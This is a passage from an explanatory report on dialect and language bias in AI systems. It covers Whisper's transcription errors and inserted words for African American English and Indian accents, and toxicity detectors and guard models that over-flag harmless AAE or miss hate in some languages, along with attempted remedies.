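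This can't account for much of the average gap, because habitual "be" was rare in Dunlap and McCoy's counts. The snippets that Koenecke and colleagues checked for AAE features had an average of 3.5 features of pronunciation and 0.5 of grammar, so pronunciation has far more opportunities to cause errors. However, errors in transcribing grammatical features can change the meaning more, as when a system leaves out a habitual "be".

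### Whisper's invented text

Whisper can also write words that nobody said. Ginjala and colleagues found that large-v3 did this far more often with Indian accents than with American ones. They used 511 recordings of Indian-accented English from Common Voice, a collection of recordings of volunteers reading sentences aloud. The table gives the number of errors per 100 words spoken.

| Whisper model | All errors | Inserted words | Other errors |
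|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 17.6 | 3.2 | 14.4 |
| Medium | 13.2 | 1.5 | 11.7 |
| Large-v3 | 19.0 | 9.6 | 9.4 |

The largest model replaced or omitted the fewest words, but it added so many extra words that it had the highest error rate. In one recording, it replaced "grow sea monkeys" with "go and see what happens". In another, it wrote "the 1st day of" over and over. With American accents, it added only about one extra word per 100.

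Whisper predicts each word from both the audio and the text it has already written. When the audio is unclear, it can add plausible words that the speaker didn't say, and once it has repeated a phrase, another repetition becomes more likely. An experiment supports this explanation. When researchers silenced 30% of each Fair-Speech recording, Whisper small inserted 51,797 words, and 86% of them were repetitions. For wav2vec 2.0, which doesn't use its earlier output to predict words, repetitions made up less than 2% of the inserted words.

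It is unclear how often large-v3 would do this with other Indian speakers. The confidence interval for its WER is 9.5% to 43.5%, which suggests that a few recordings produced many of the inserted words. The problem can also appear with other accents. After the researchers added long silences to the recordings, the WER fell from 19.2% to 14.5% for Indian accents and rose from 7.7% to 30.4% for accents from England.

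Invented text explains little of the higher error rate for Black speakers. In Fair-Speech, large-v3 inserted about 1.3 words per 100 for Black speakers, twice the rate for white speakers, but these insertions made up only about an eighth of its errors on Black speakers' speech. For Indian accents, insertions made up about half of all errors.

### Training on more AAE speech

Larger and newer models don't reliably close gaps between accents. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets, which covered second-language speakers and regional accents from the British Isles, but not AAE. For each dataset, they compared a standard accent with the accent that had the highest average WER. The gap shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight. Choosing the worst accent makes the gaps look large, and 16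 systems may be too few to detect a slow improvement, but the gaps did not shrink steadily across the datasets.

Developers may not notice such gaps because they rarely test for them. Of the 61 evaluations on English datasets that Metzger and colleagues counted in the reports on these systems, only 12 used a dataset intended to cover several accents.

More direct remedies have had better results. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) describes using a dialect classifier to find recordings of African American English (AAE) and then training a speech recogniser further on them. This reduced the word error rate for AAE by 7.7% and the gap in error rate between AAE and Mainstream American English by 38.9%.

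Both figures are relative. Suppose the WER was 20% for AAE and 16% for MAE. Cutting the AAE rate by 7.7% would lower it to about 18.5%. If the MAE rate stayed the same, the gap would shrink from 4 points to about 2.5, or by nearly 39%. A modest improvement in accuracy can therefore remove a large part of a small gap.

Recordings from Black communities can also serve as training data. When Li and colleagues trained Whisper further on part of CORAAL, its average WER on the rest fell from 34.4% to 27.2%. But its WER on the documentary about Princeville rose from 29% to 82%. The researchers conclude that the benefit may not carry over to other recordings of AAE. They don't explain the increase, but an error rate this high may mean that the training damaged the model more generally.

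Ezema and colleagues trained Whisper on roughly equal amounts of speech by Black and white tutors. On other recordings from the same platform, the word error rate fell from 44% to 35% for Black tutors and from 32% to 28% for white tutors. The rate for Black tutors had been 37% higher than the rate for white tutors, and after training it was 26% higher. However, the difference between the two groups' improvements was not statistically significant on the researchers' main measure of accuracy.

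These results support collecting more AAE speech, but from many places and with different kinds of equipment. A system whose AAE training data comes only from interviews in a few towns may learn the sound of those recordings along with the dialect.

### How the errors affect users

People often adapt to a system that misunderstands them. Ezema and colleagues cite interviews by Harrington and colleagues with older Black adults who had to change how they spoke when they used Google Home to look for health information. Cunningham and colleagues call such adjustments "invisible labor". A low error rate in everyday use may therefore hide the effort some users make to be understood.

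The WER counts harmless errors, such as leaving out a repeated phrase, the same as serious ones. To estimate how often the meaning survived, Li and colleagues compared embeddings of Whisper's transcripts with embeddings of human transcripts. Among utterances with a WER above 30%, 77% had a similarity above 0.5, which the researchers describe as at least moderate. This suggests that many bad transcripts still convey the general topic. They may still be unsafe to use, because leaving out a word like "not" can reverse the meaning without changing the topic.

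Ezema and colleagues measured how transcription affects the feedback tutors receive. The tutoring platform transcribes lessons, uses a classifier to count remarks that encourage students to think, such as "Do you agree with Juan that the answer is 7/10?", and tells tutors how often they make them. Human experts found such remarks in 27.1% of Black tutors' utterances and 23.3% of white tutors'. The classifier found them in 25.5% and 22.2% when it used human transcripts, but in 20.2% and 19.8% when it used Whisper's, so the difference between the two groups almost disappeared.

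The lead is uncertain, because each group had only 13 tutors and the difference in the experts' counts was not statistically significant. But the classifier clearly lost more accuracy for Black tutors. When it used Whisper's transcripts, its F1 score fell from 0.66 to 0.51 for Black tutors and from 0.64 to 0.54 for white tutors. After the additional training, the score rose to 0.58 for Black tutors and stayed at 0.54 for white tutors.

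Training the classifier on Whisper's flawed transcripts, so that it would handle transcription errors better, worked less well, raising the score for Black tutors by only 0.01 and lowering the score for white tutors by 0.03. The platform uses the results to coach tutors, not to evaluate them, which limits the harm. If a school used the same counts to decide whom to rehire, Black tutors could lose credit for good teaching because Whisper had transcribed their speech incorrectly.

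## Why do toxicity detectors flag harmless African American English?

A toxicity detector estimates how likely a text is to be insulting, threatening or hateful, and websites use its scores to hide comments or send them to a moderator. One of the most widely used is Perspective API, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that it handled up to 500 million requests a day. Jigsaw will shut it down after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

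Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, tested the toxicity detector Perspective on pairs of phrases with the same meaning. It scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", which is harmless in AAE, at 95%. Spelling can also raise a score. Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, found that Perspective scored "I can't forget you" at 4% and "Cant fuhgit you" at 24%. For the same two phrases, the score from Detoxify, an open-source detector, rose from 3% to 76%, and the score from a version designed to be less biased rose from 2% to 53%.

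The researchers picked these examples to illustrate the problem, so the examples don't show how common it is. The most likely cause is the training data. Detectors learn from posts that people have labelled, and in several widely used datasets the words typical of AAE appear mostly in posts labelled as abusive. Some of those posts are abusive, and others are mislabelled.

### Guessing a tweet's dialect

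Tweets don't come with a dialect label, so most of this research relies on an estimator from Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*. They took 59.2 million tweets from 2013 that included a location and looked up who lived there, using census areas of about 600 to 3,000 people. Their model has four categories of language, one each for the white, Black, Hispanic and Asian populations, and it repeatedly reassigns every word in every tweet to one of them. Leaving out two small correction terms, the probability of assigning a word to a category is proportional to

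*f* × (*n* + 10*π*)

Here *f* is this word's share of the category's words, *n* is the number of the tweet's other words already in the category, and *π* is the group's share of the population where the author tweets.

Suppose a word makes up 0.04% of the Black category and 0.01% of the white category. Three of the tweet's other words are in the Black category and six are in the white one. The author's neighbourhood is 40% Black and 60% white, which adds 4 to the Black count and 6 to the white count. The Black category therefore gets a weight of 0.04 × (3 + 4) = 0.28 and the white category gets 0.01 × (6 + 6) = 0.12, so the model assigns the word to the Black category with a probability of 0.28 / 0.40, or 70%. After hundreds of rounds, each category has its own typical vocabulary, which other researchers can use to score tweets whose location they don't know.

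The estimator picks up real features of AAE. Habitual "be" was about 12 times as common in tweets by users it aligned with the Black category as in tweets by users it aligned with the white category. But it learns from individual words, and it can't separate words typical of a dialect from words typical of subjects that people in Black neighbourhoods often tweet about. *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (2020) found two topics that were especially common in abusive tweets, and one of them was strongly associated with AAE. Some of the apparent reaction to dialect may therefore be a reaction to subject matter.

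Resende and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing sentences with similar meanings and controlling for grammar and other features of the language. Heavy use of AAE expressions still raised toxicity scores in most cases. The effect was weaker in transcripts of spoken interviews than in tweets and YouTube videos.

### How large was the gap?

Sap and colleagues studied two datasets that paid online workers had labelled. The Davidson dataset has about 25,000 tweets labelled "hate speech", "offensive" or "neither". Its creators found the tweets by searching for hate-speech terms from the online list Hatebase. The Founta dataset has about 100,000 tweets labelled "hateful", "abusive", "spam" or "normal".

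The researchers trained a classifier on each dataset and tested it on tweets not used in training. The Davidson classifier wrongly marked 46.3% of AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of white-aligned tweets, the study's approximation of MAE. The Founta classifier wrongly marked 26.0% of AAE tweets and 4.5% of white-aligned tweets as abusive. It also classified as normal 30.5% of the white-aligned tweets that people had labelled hateful, abusive or spam, compared with 4.2% of such tweets in AAE.

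The 46.3% figure is less precise than it looks. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, split the Davidson dataset the same way and found that people had labelled 97% of the AAE tweets in the test portion as toxic, which left only 49 that a classifier could wrongly flag. With so few tweets, the rate could easily be off by 14 percentage points in either direction, although even 32% would be far above 9%. The Founta figures are probably more reliable, since people had labelled a smaller share of that dataset's AAE tweets (71%) as toxic.

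In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained simple classifiers on five datasets, including these two. They then ran the classifiers on tweets by people whose language the estimator strongly aligned with either the Black or the white category. The classifier trained on the Davidson dataset marked 17.3% of Black-aligned tweets as offensive, compared with 6.5% of white-aligned ones, and 4.9% as hate speech, compared with 1.9%. In nearly every comparison, the classifiers gave Black-aligned tweets the negative label more often. The main exception was a "racism" label that one classifier gave to 0.1% of Black-aligned tweets and 0.3% of white-aligned ones.

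Nobody had labelled these tweets for abuse, so the comparison can't show that the flagged ones were harmless. Xia and colleagues assume that all 20,000 AAE tweets in one of their tests are non-toxic. This can't be strictly true, but the error probably makes little difference. Their standard classifier marked 16.44% of the tweets as abusive. If 3% really were abusive and the classifier caught them all, the false positive rate would still be (16.44 − 3) / 97, or 13.9%.

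Sap and colleagues also tested for racial bias without a dialect estimator, using tweets by 3,184 white and 374 African American people who had reported their race in a survey. The Davidson classifier's average probability for "offensive" was 20.0% for tweets by African American users and 13.5% for tweets by white users. This gap is smaller than the one between dialects, which is expected if dialect matters, because many African Americans tweet partly or entirely in MAE.

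### How a harmless word becomes a false signal

Suppose a training set has 10,000 tweets, of which 2,000 are labelled abusive. The word "ass" appears in 400 of the abusive tweets and 100 of the others. A simple classifier multiplies the odds of abuse by how much more common the word is in abusive tweets:

(400 / 2,000) / (100 / 8,000) = 16

Before the classifier processes any words, the odds that a sentence is abusive are 2,000 to 8,000, or 0.25. The word "ass" raises them to 0.25 × 16 = 4, which is a probability of 80%. If no other word in "I saw his ass yesterday" changes the odds, the classifier will flag the sentence.

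Now suppose 240 of the 400 "abusive" tweets with the word were harmless and written in AAE, and annotators had misread them. With the right labels, the word would appear in 160 abusive tweets and 340 others. The probability of abuse would be 160 / 500, or 32%, and the detector would not flag the sentence.

A classifier trained on correct labels can still flag harmless tweets if the researchers collected an unrepresentative sample. If they searched for slurs and so missed 240 of the 340 harmless tweets, the probability would be 160 / 260, or 62%, and the classifier would flag the sentence again. Davidson and colleagues think something like this happened with the Davidson dataset. Its creators searched for thousands of terms, but a few that are common in AAE appeared so often on Twitter that they brought in a disproportionate number of AAE tweets.

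Sap and colleagues looked for such words in the real datasets. In a simple classifier trained on the Founta dataset, the strongest signals of hate were two forms of the n-word that are common in AAE. When the researchers left out tweets containing them, the correlation between AAE and the "hateful" label fell from 0.141 to 0.047. But the correlation with "abusive" rose slightly, from 0.355 to 0.376, and no other single word accounted for it.

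Two words explain only part of the difference in flagged tweets that Davidson and colleagues found. The n-word in its "-a" spelling appeared in 2.25% of Black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones, and "bitch" appeared in 1.7% and 0.5%. The classifier trained on the Davidson dataset marked almost every tweet with either word as offensive or hateful, whichever group it came from. It flagged 22.2% of Black-aligned tweets and 8.4% of white-aligned ones, a difference of 13.8 points, and the two words can explain at most about 3.3 of those points (2.1 + 1.2). The rest must come from other words. Some will be other insults or profanity, but harmless words such as "finna" can also become signals of abuse if they often appear next to slurs in the training data.

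### What the annotators knew and believed

Annotators usually see only the text of a tweet. To test whether more information changes their judgement, Sap and colleagues had online workers rate 1,351 tweets under three conditions, with five ratings per tweet in each. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and the third also saw the author's likely race, inferred from the dialect. The table shows how often workers answered "yes" for AAE tweets.

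| Workers saw | Could offend someone | Offends me |
|---|---|---|
| Only the tweet | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| The likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| The author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All the reductions were statistically significant except the effect of dialect on whether workers were offended themselves. The reason the ratings fell is less clear. The instructions for the second and third groups also explained that the n-word and the suffix "-ass" are harmless in AAE or when Black people use them. Workers may have been following this advice, or trying not to seem prejudiced, rather than understanding the tweets better. The experiment also had no ratings by AAE speakers to compare against, so some tweets that workers stopped calling offensive may have been offensive.

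Annotators' own beliefs seem to matter less. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their views. Five of the posts were in AAE and contained no swear words. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate these posts as racist, but the correlation was only 0.089, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. No belief was significantly related to how offensive people found the AAE posts.

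In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, including 270 in AAE, some of which contained profanity. This time conservative annotators rated the AAE posts as somewhat more offensive and more racist. The difference in racism ratings was more than twice as large for posts containing the n-word. Beliefs had a much stronger effect on ratings of posts that expressed prejudice against Black people. In the first study, annotators with more racist beliefs tended to rate such posts as less offensive (a correlation of −0.513). Choosing annotators by their views would therefore probably do more to help a detector catch racism than to stop it flagging AAE.

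Hiring Black annotators may not be enough either. In the first study, Black and white participants gave the AAE posts similar offensiveness ratings. The study didn't test whether the participants spoke AAE, and fluency may matter more than race. In the anger detection research, the in-group annotators were both African American and fluent in AAE, and they did judge tweets differently from the other annotators.

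Even annotators with expertise in discrimination may not label AAE well. Feminist and anti-racism activists labeled one of the five datasets that Davidson and colleagues examined, and the classifier trained on it still marked Black-aligned tweets as sexist about twice as often as white-aligned ones (2.3% and 1.2%). None of these studies trained a detector on labels from AAE speakers, so how much this would help is unknown.

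### Reclaimed slurs

Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur by using it among themselves in a friendly or neutral way. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) included 81 such cases in *HateCheck*, a test of 3,728 short English texts. They used it to test Perspective, a commercial detector called SiftNinja, and two versions of the language model BERT, one trained on the Davidson dataset and one on the Founta dataset. The table shows how often each correctly classified the reclaimed uses as not hateful. The figure for Perspective on "queer" follows from its overall score.

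| Reclaimed word | Cases | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The n-word | 19 | 89.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| An anti-gay slur in two forms | 32 | 0% | 6.2% | 0% | 0% |
| "Queer" | 15 | 0% | 73.3% | 80% | 0% |
| "Bitch" | 15 | 100% | 93.3% | 73.3% | 100% |
| All | 81 | 39.5% | 33.3% | 28.4% | 18.5% |

Only the 19 cases with the n-word bear directly on AAE, and three of the four detectors got all of them wrong. Swearing in general wasn't the problem, since every detector was right at least 98% of the time on 100 harmless sentences with profanity, such as one about wanting to get "the f*ck out of here".

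The model trained on the Davidson dataset did far better on the n-word, although the same dataset produced the largest gap between dialects in the earlier tests. It probably did better because the dataset has a separate "offensive" label. Annotators often chose that label over "hateful" for tweets containing the n-word, and Röttger and colleagues counted it as not hateful. A website using the model might therefore leave these tweets up if it hides only hate speech, but would remove them if it also hides offensive posts. Neither outcome would be evidence that the model recognises how the speaker is using the word.

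### Hiding the dialect and changing the data

Xia and colleagues tried to stop a classifier from using dialect at all. Their system has an encoder, which turns a tweet into a list of numbers, and two programs that read the list. One predicts whether the tweet is abusive, and the other, the adversary, predicts whether it is in AAE. The adversary first learns to recognise the dialect. The researchers then adjust the encoder and the abuse classifier to minimise

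*α* × (error in predicting abuse) + (1 − *α*) × (distance of the adversary's answer from 50%)

With *α* set at 0.05, most of the weight is on reducing the adversary's predictions to guesses. The two steps alternate, so the adversary is repeatedly trained to detect remaining traces of the dialect, and the encoder is trained to remove them.

Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, changed the training data instead. One of their methods kept only the third of the Founta dataset that was hardest for a model to learn. Easy examples tend to pair a swear word with a toxic label, so removing them weakens the association.

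Their other method changed labels. They used GPT-3 to rewrite toxic-labelled AAE tweets in MAE. If a classifier judged the rewrite harmless, they relabelled the original as harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels. The researchers checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84% on average.

| Method | Training data | False positives on AAE | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding the dialect | Founta | 20.9% → 17.7% | 66.2 → 66.8 |
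| Hiding the dialect | Davidson | 38.3% → 42.6% | 75.2 → 76.1 |
| Keeping hard examples | Founta | 16.8% → 13.7% | 92.3 → 92.6 |
| Relabelling | Founta | 16.8% → 12.7% | 92.3 → 91.6 |

The F1 scores of the two papers aren't comparable because they group the labels differently. Hiding the dialect lowered overall accuracy by about 1 percentage point on each dataset. The method's failure on the Davidson dataset may be due to chance, since the test included only 49 harmless AAE tweets. But the rate of "offensive" labels also rose, from 23.7% to 24.3%, on the 20,000 tweets that Xia and colleagues assumed to be harmless.

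A more basic problem with hiding the dialect is that a classifier needs it to interpret some words, which can be friendly in AAE and hostile elsewhere. In practice the researchers removed only part of the information about dialect. When they continued training to remove more, the classifier became much worse at detecting abuse.

Relabelling reduced false positives the most, but GPT-3 often changed more than the dialect. In one tweet about someone who "needs anger management", it replaced the n-word with "guy". If the classifier then judges the tweet harmless, this may be because the slur is gone. Zhou and colleagues warn against using the method in real systems, partly because GPT-3's training data probably contained little AAE. The small drop in F1 is hard to interpret because the test labels contain the same bias, so a fairer model would lose points for disagreeing with them.

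Neither method eliminated the gap between African American and white authors. Among tweets by people who had reported their race, the original classifier flagged 12.6% of those by African American authors and 7.2% of those by white authors. Relabelling lowered these rates to 10.6% and 6.9%. Keeping only hard examples lowered the original rates to 11.7% and 6.4%, but raised the ratio between them from 1.74 to 1.84.

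The main results of both papers also leave out how much real abuse in AAE the new models missed. A detector that never flagged AAE would have a false positive rate of zero for AAE, but it would fail to protect AAE speakers from abuse by other AAE speakers.

### After Perspective

Jigsaw retrained Perspective without announcing every update, so the tool's bias against AAE may have changed over the years. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which a later version labelled 49% fewer prompts toxic than an earlier version had, using the same well-known set. Outsiders also can't determine why Perspective over-flags AAE, because Jigsaw didn't document who its annotators were.

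Perspective's bias can persist in language models even after the service ends. Google and DeepMind have reported using Perspective to remove toxic text from the training data of language models, which may make AAE even scarcer in that data. Researchers have also used Perspective to score the text that such models produce, but because this test has the same errors as the filter, it is unlikely to reveal what the filter removed.

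Possible replacements have some of the same weaknesses. Detoxify was trained on data that Jigsaw released and, according to its documentation, treats profanity as toxic whatever the author's intent. OpenAI can change the model behind its free moderation service without users knowing. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are language models that classify text using a policy written by the operator. The operator could explain in the policy that certain words are often harmless in AAE, much as Sap and colleagues did in their instructions to annotators.

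Hartmann and colleagues compared how these systems are designed but didn't test them on AAE, so we can't assume that they make errors at the rates found in 2019 or that they have solved the problem. Törnberg (2026) found that newer models, including GPT-5, label messages angry more often when they are written in AAE, which is a reason to test these systems before relying on them.

Better language skills alone won't enable a detector to judge words that would be friendly from one person and abusive from another. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that detectors also consider who is speaking, whom they are addressing and what came before. This would help with reclaimed slurs, but websites would have to process more personal data about their users, including people who already face abuse because of who they are.

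## How does toxicity detection fail across languages?

A multilingual toxicity detector can mark harmless posts as toxic in one language (over-flagging) and miss abuse in another (under-protection), even if it uses the same settings for both. Over-flagging silences people who have done nothing wrong, while under-protection leaves the targets of abuse exposed.

### One threshold for every language

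Most detectors give each post a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold. Suppose a detector gives these invented scores to eight posts in each of two languages:

| | Harmless posts | Hateful posts |
|---|---|---|
| Language A | 0.30, 0.45, 0.55, 0.65 | 0.60, 0.75, 0.85, 0.95 |
| Language B | 0.00, 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 | 0.30, 0.45, 0.55, 0.65 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the detector catches all the hateful posts in language A but also flags half of the harmless ones. In language B, it flags no harmless posts but misses half of the hateful ones. Yet it separates hateful from harmless posts equally well in both languages, because the scores in B follow the same pattern as those in A but are 0.3 lower. With thresholds of 0.7 for A and 0.4 for B, it would flag no harmless posts and miss one hateful post in each language.

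Researchers can measure this ability to separate posts without choosing a threshold by using the AUC. This is the share of all pairs of one hateful and one harmless post in which the hateful post scores higher. Each language here has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs, and only one is in the wrong order, so the AUC is 15 / 16, or 0.94. Guessing would give 0.5. When the AUC is close to 0.5, changing the threshold mostly exchanges one kind of error for the other.

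*Aya Model* (2024) describes translating a set of non-toxic English prompts into other languages. Toxicity scores for the same prompts were consistently higher in some languages than in others, although the translations may have added some toxicity.

### Test cases by native speakers

To compare languages, researchers need examples of harmless and hateful text in each one. For *Multilingual HateCheck*, Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues (2022) had native-speaking experts write 36,582 short cases in ten languages. The experts freely adapted the cases from the English HateCheck. A case counts as hateful if it attacks a protected group, such as women or Muslims, or attacks someone for belonging to one.

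The researchers used the cases to test a version of XLM-RoBERTa with additional training on tweets. They had taught it to detect hate using labelled posts in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, so in the other languages it relied on cross-lingual transfer. The table shows the percentage of cases it got right.

| Type of case | Right answer | Italian | Polish | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
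| Hate with a slur | Hateful | 52.1 | 51.1 | 76.9 | 64.4 |
| Hate without explicit insults | Hateful | 62.1 | 55.7 | 75.2 | 85.0 |
| Praise for a protected group | Harmless | 81.4 | 73.8 | 47.6 | 40.0 |
| Hate quoted in order to condemn it | Harmless | 37.9 | 61.4 | 10.3 | 17.1 |
| Negated hate ("I don't hate…") | Harmless | 33.6 | 35.0 | 17.9 | 10.0 |

In Arabic and Hindi, the model marked more than half of the positive statements about protected groups as hateful. This over-flagging partly explains its higher scores on hateful cases in these languages. The model missed about half of the hate that contained slurs in Polish and more than half in Spanish, although Spanish was one of its training languages.

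The model performed poorly on negated hate and condemnations of hate (often called counter-speech) in all ten languages. Both contain hateful phrases, which suggests that the model relied on those phrases and made little use of the words around them. Its F1 score was 84.7 out of 100 on ordinary Spanish tweets but only 69.5 on the Spanish test cases, so testing on ordinary tweets had hidden much of the problem.

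### Five systems in eleven languages

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open systems on these cases and the English HateCheck. Sabadin and Harding are executives at Tuteliq, which develops software to detect harmful behaviour in online conversations, and Kingston is one of its advisers. They didn't test Tuteliq's products, but they have a commercial interest in their argument that detectors should judge behaviour instead of wording.

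The simplest system is a list of offensive words, and another is a toxicity classifier built on XLM-RoBERTa. The other three are guard models, which are language models that check whether messages to or from a chatbot are safe. They are a small and a larger version of Qwen3Guard, which reportedly covers 119 languages, and PolyGuard, which covers 17.

Each system had to give higher scores to hateful cases than to harmless ones. The hateful cases, about 140 per language, contained no slurs, profanity or explicit insults. The harmless ones, about 900 per language, included negated hate, friendly profanity and counter-speech. In most languages, the guard models received only a sample of the harmless cases. A system that only detects hateful words should do badly, because the harmless cases contain more of them.

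The researchers compared the systems with individual native speakers who had labelled the same cases. People gave yes-or-no answers, so the measure for them is balanced accuracy:

(share of hateful cases caught + share of harmless cases passed) / 2

For yes-or-no answers, this equals the AUC, which makes the comparison possible. The word list also gives only yes-or-no answers. The table shows six of the eleven languages.

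| Language | Native speakers | PolyGuard | Qwen3Guard 8B | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Classifier | Word list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Spanish | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| French | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Polish | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Arabic | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Hindi in Latin script | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

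In 51 of the 55 combinations of five systems and eleven languages, the system did reliably worse than native speakers. Three of the four exceptions are the guard models in French, where the native speakers set a low standard by marking 55% of the harmless cases as hateful. The fourth is PolyGuard in Dutch, which did almost as well as the native speakers.

More capable guard models did better in most languages, but improved little or not at all in Arabic and romanised Hindi (Hindi in Latin script), where the models were weakest. Across the other nine languages, the average AUC rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for both the larger version and PolyGuard. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in romanised Hindi it stayed at 0.54. An average across all the languages would show the improvement but hide this growing gap. The larger Qwen3Guard missed 9% of the hateful cases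 in English, 63% in Arabic and 77% in romanised Hindi.

A fixed threshold can produce different error rates across languages. The classifier's typical score for a harmless case was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. With a threshold of 0.5, it missed 54% of the hateful cases in French and 25% in Portuguese, and wrongly flagged 42% of the harmless cases in French and 58% in Portuguese. Separate thresholds would make these rates more even, but the classifier would still be poor at separating hateful cases from harmless ones, because its AUC is only 0.53 in French and 0.62 in Portuguese.

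### How reliable are these gaps?

A gap between a detector's best and worst languages can arise by chance. If a detector has a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages and researchers test 100 cases per language, the highest and lowest measured rates will differ by 9.2 percentage points on average. Sabadin and colleagues therefore compared each gap with the gap expected if the detector worked equally well in every language.

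The larger Qwen3Guard's rates of missed hate differed by 68.6 points between languages, compared with 23.5 expected by chance, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers present PolyGuard as both over-flagging and under-protecting Arabic most. It flagged 69% of the harmless cases in Arabic, its highest rate in any language, and missed 16% of the hate, its highest rate except in romanised Hindi. But its rates of over-flagging differed by only 12.3 points between languages, slightly less than the 12.6 expected by chance. There is therefore good evidence that PolyGuard misses more hate in Arabic, but only weak evidence that it also over-flags Arabic more than other languages.

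The test also used the guard models outside their intended purpose, which is to judge requests to a chatbot under a broad safety policy. A guard model might reasonably mark a message that quotes hate as unsafe. Each language also had only about 20 distinct templates for hate without explicit insults, so a few awkward ones could shift that language's scores.

Arabic and Hindi each have hundreds of millions of speakers, so their low scores may have more to do with the form of the language tested than with the language itself. The Arabic cases are in the Egyptian dialect, which differs considerably from formal written Arabic. Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2025) tested five language models on 60 language varieties and found that a change of dialect can affect the models' toxicity judgements. The low Arabic scores may therefore be partly a dialect problem, like that of African American English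 (AAE) within English.

The kind of error also depends on the system, so we can't predict from the language alone whether a detector will over-flag its speakers or under-protect them. The model that Röttger and colleagues tested marked most positive statements in romanised Hindi as hateful, but the Qwen3Guard models missed most of the hate in romanised Hindi.

### Labels from local speakers

For *AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025), native speakers of 15 African languages labelled tweets as hateful, abusive or neutral. Hateful and abusive tweets were difficult to find because a word that is offensive in one region can be harmless in another. In northern Nigeria, for example, *aboki* means "friend", but in the south it can be an insult. Most of the Hausa tweets in a first sample were neutral, although the researchers had used hateful and abusive keywords to find them.

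Training on local labels can matter more than a model's size. A fairly small model trained on the labelled tweets from all 15 languages had an average F1 score of about 78, while GPT-4o, a much larger model, scored about 72 with 20 examples in its prompt. The difference was especially large in Hausa (82 versus 58) and Tigrinya (78 versus 60).

This advantage depends on having enough examples of each kind. The Yorùbá data contained only 150 hateful tweets, and the smaller model's F1 score for identifying hate was 7. Training on other languages raised it only to 12, compared with 53 for GPT-4o.

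*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. OpenAI's o3, the best of them, had F1 scores from 80 in Thai to 89 in Indonesian. Pangea, an open multilingual model not originally trained on Tagalog, scored only 54 in that language. When the researchers trained the open models further on labelled posts, including 5,000 in Tagalog, Pangea's Tagalog score rose to 68.

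Additional training on labelled posts didn't always help. The Ministral model's score in Indonesian fell from 67 to 56, perhaps because the Indonesian training data contained relatively few hateful posts. Accuracy on counter-speech, meaning posts that condemn hate, often rose but stayed below 50%, which is worse than guessing. Ng and colleagues suggest that the training data contained plenty of open hate but little counter-speech.

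### What translation leaves out

Developers often translate English safety data because this is much cheaper than paying native speakers to collect and label posts. According to Sabadin and colleagues, Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard rely substantially on machine translation. Even accurate translations of English data leave out insults that English speakers don't use.

de Wynter, Watts and colleagues (2024), in *RTP-LX*, tried to fill this gap. Professional translators adapted about 1,000 English prompts into other languages, replacing American references with local ones where they could. For most languages, the researchers also collected 50 to 100 local prompts that contained no profanity, were hard to translate into English and could lead to an answer that would offend native speakers. In Thailand, for example, even a neutral question about the role of a monarch could do so. A detector trained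 on translated American posts would have little reason to treat that question as sensitive.

The groups that need protection also differ between languages and countries. Multilingual HateCheck includes abuse of lower-caste people only in Hindi. Ng and colleagues asked local experts to consult each country's laws, and added people living with HIV as a protected group for the Philippines and Vietnam. A dataset translated from English covers these groups only if the original mentions them.

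In May 2024, de Wynter and colleagues tested ten models and found them fairly good at detecting insults, violence and sexual content, but poor at detecting bias and subtle slights. A list of toxic words would have caught only about 24% of the toxic prompts, and a smaller share of the local ones. The models agreed less with human labels in languages with less online data. Their false positive rates on harmless text ranged from nearly zero for Llama Guard to as much as 40% for the small Gemma 2B.

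SEAHateCheck consists mainly of 655 English templates that models translated and native speakers corrected. Such corrections improve the wording, and the dataset is useful for comparing languages, but it can't test how well a detector handles kinds of hate that are missing from the English templates.

### Mixed languages and unfamiliar scripts

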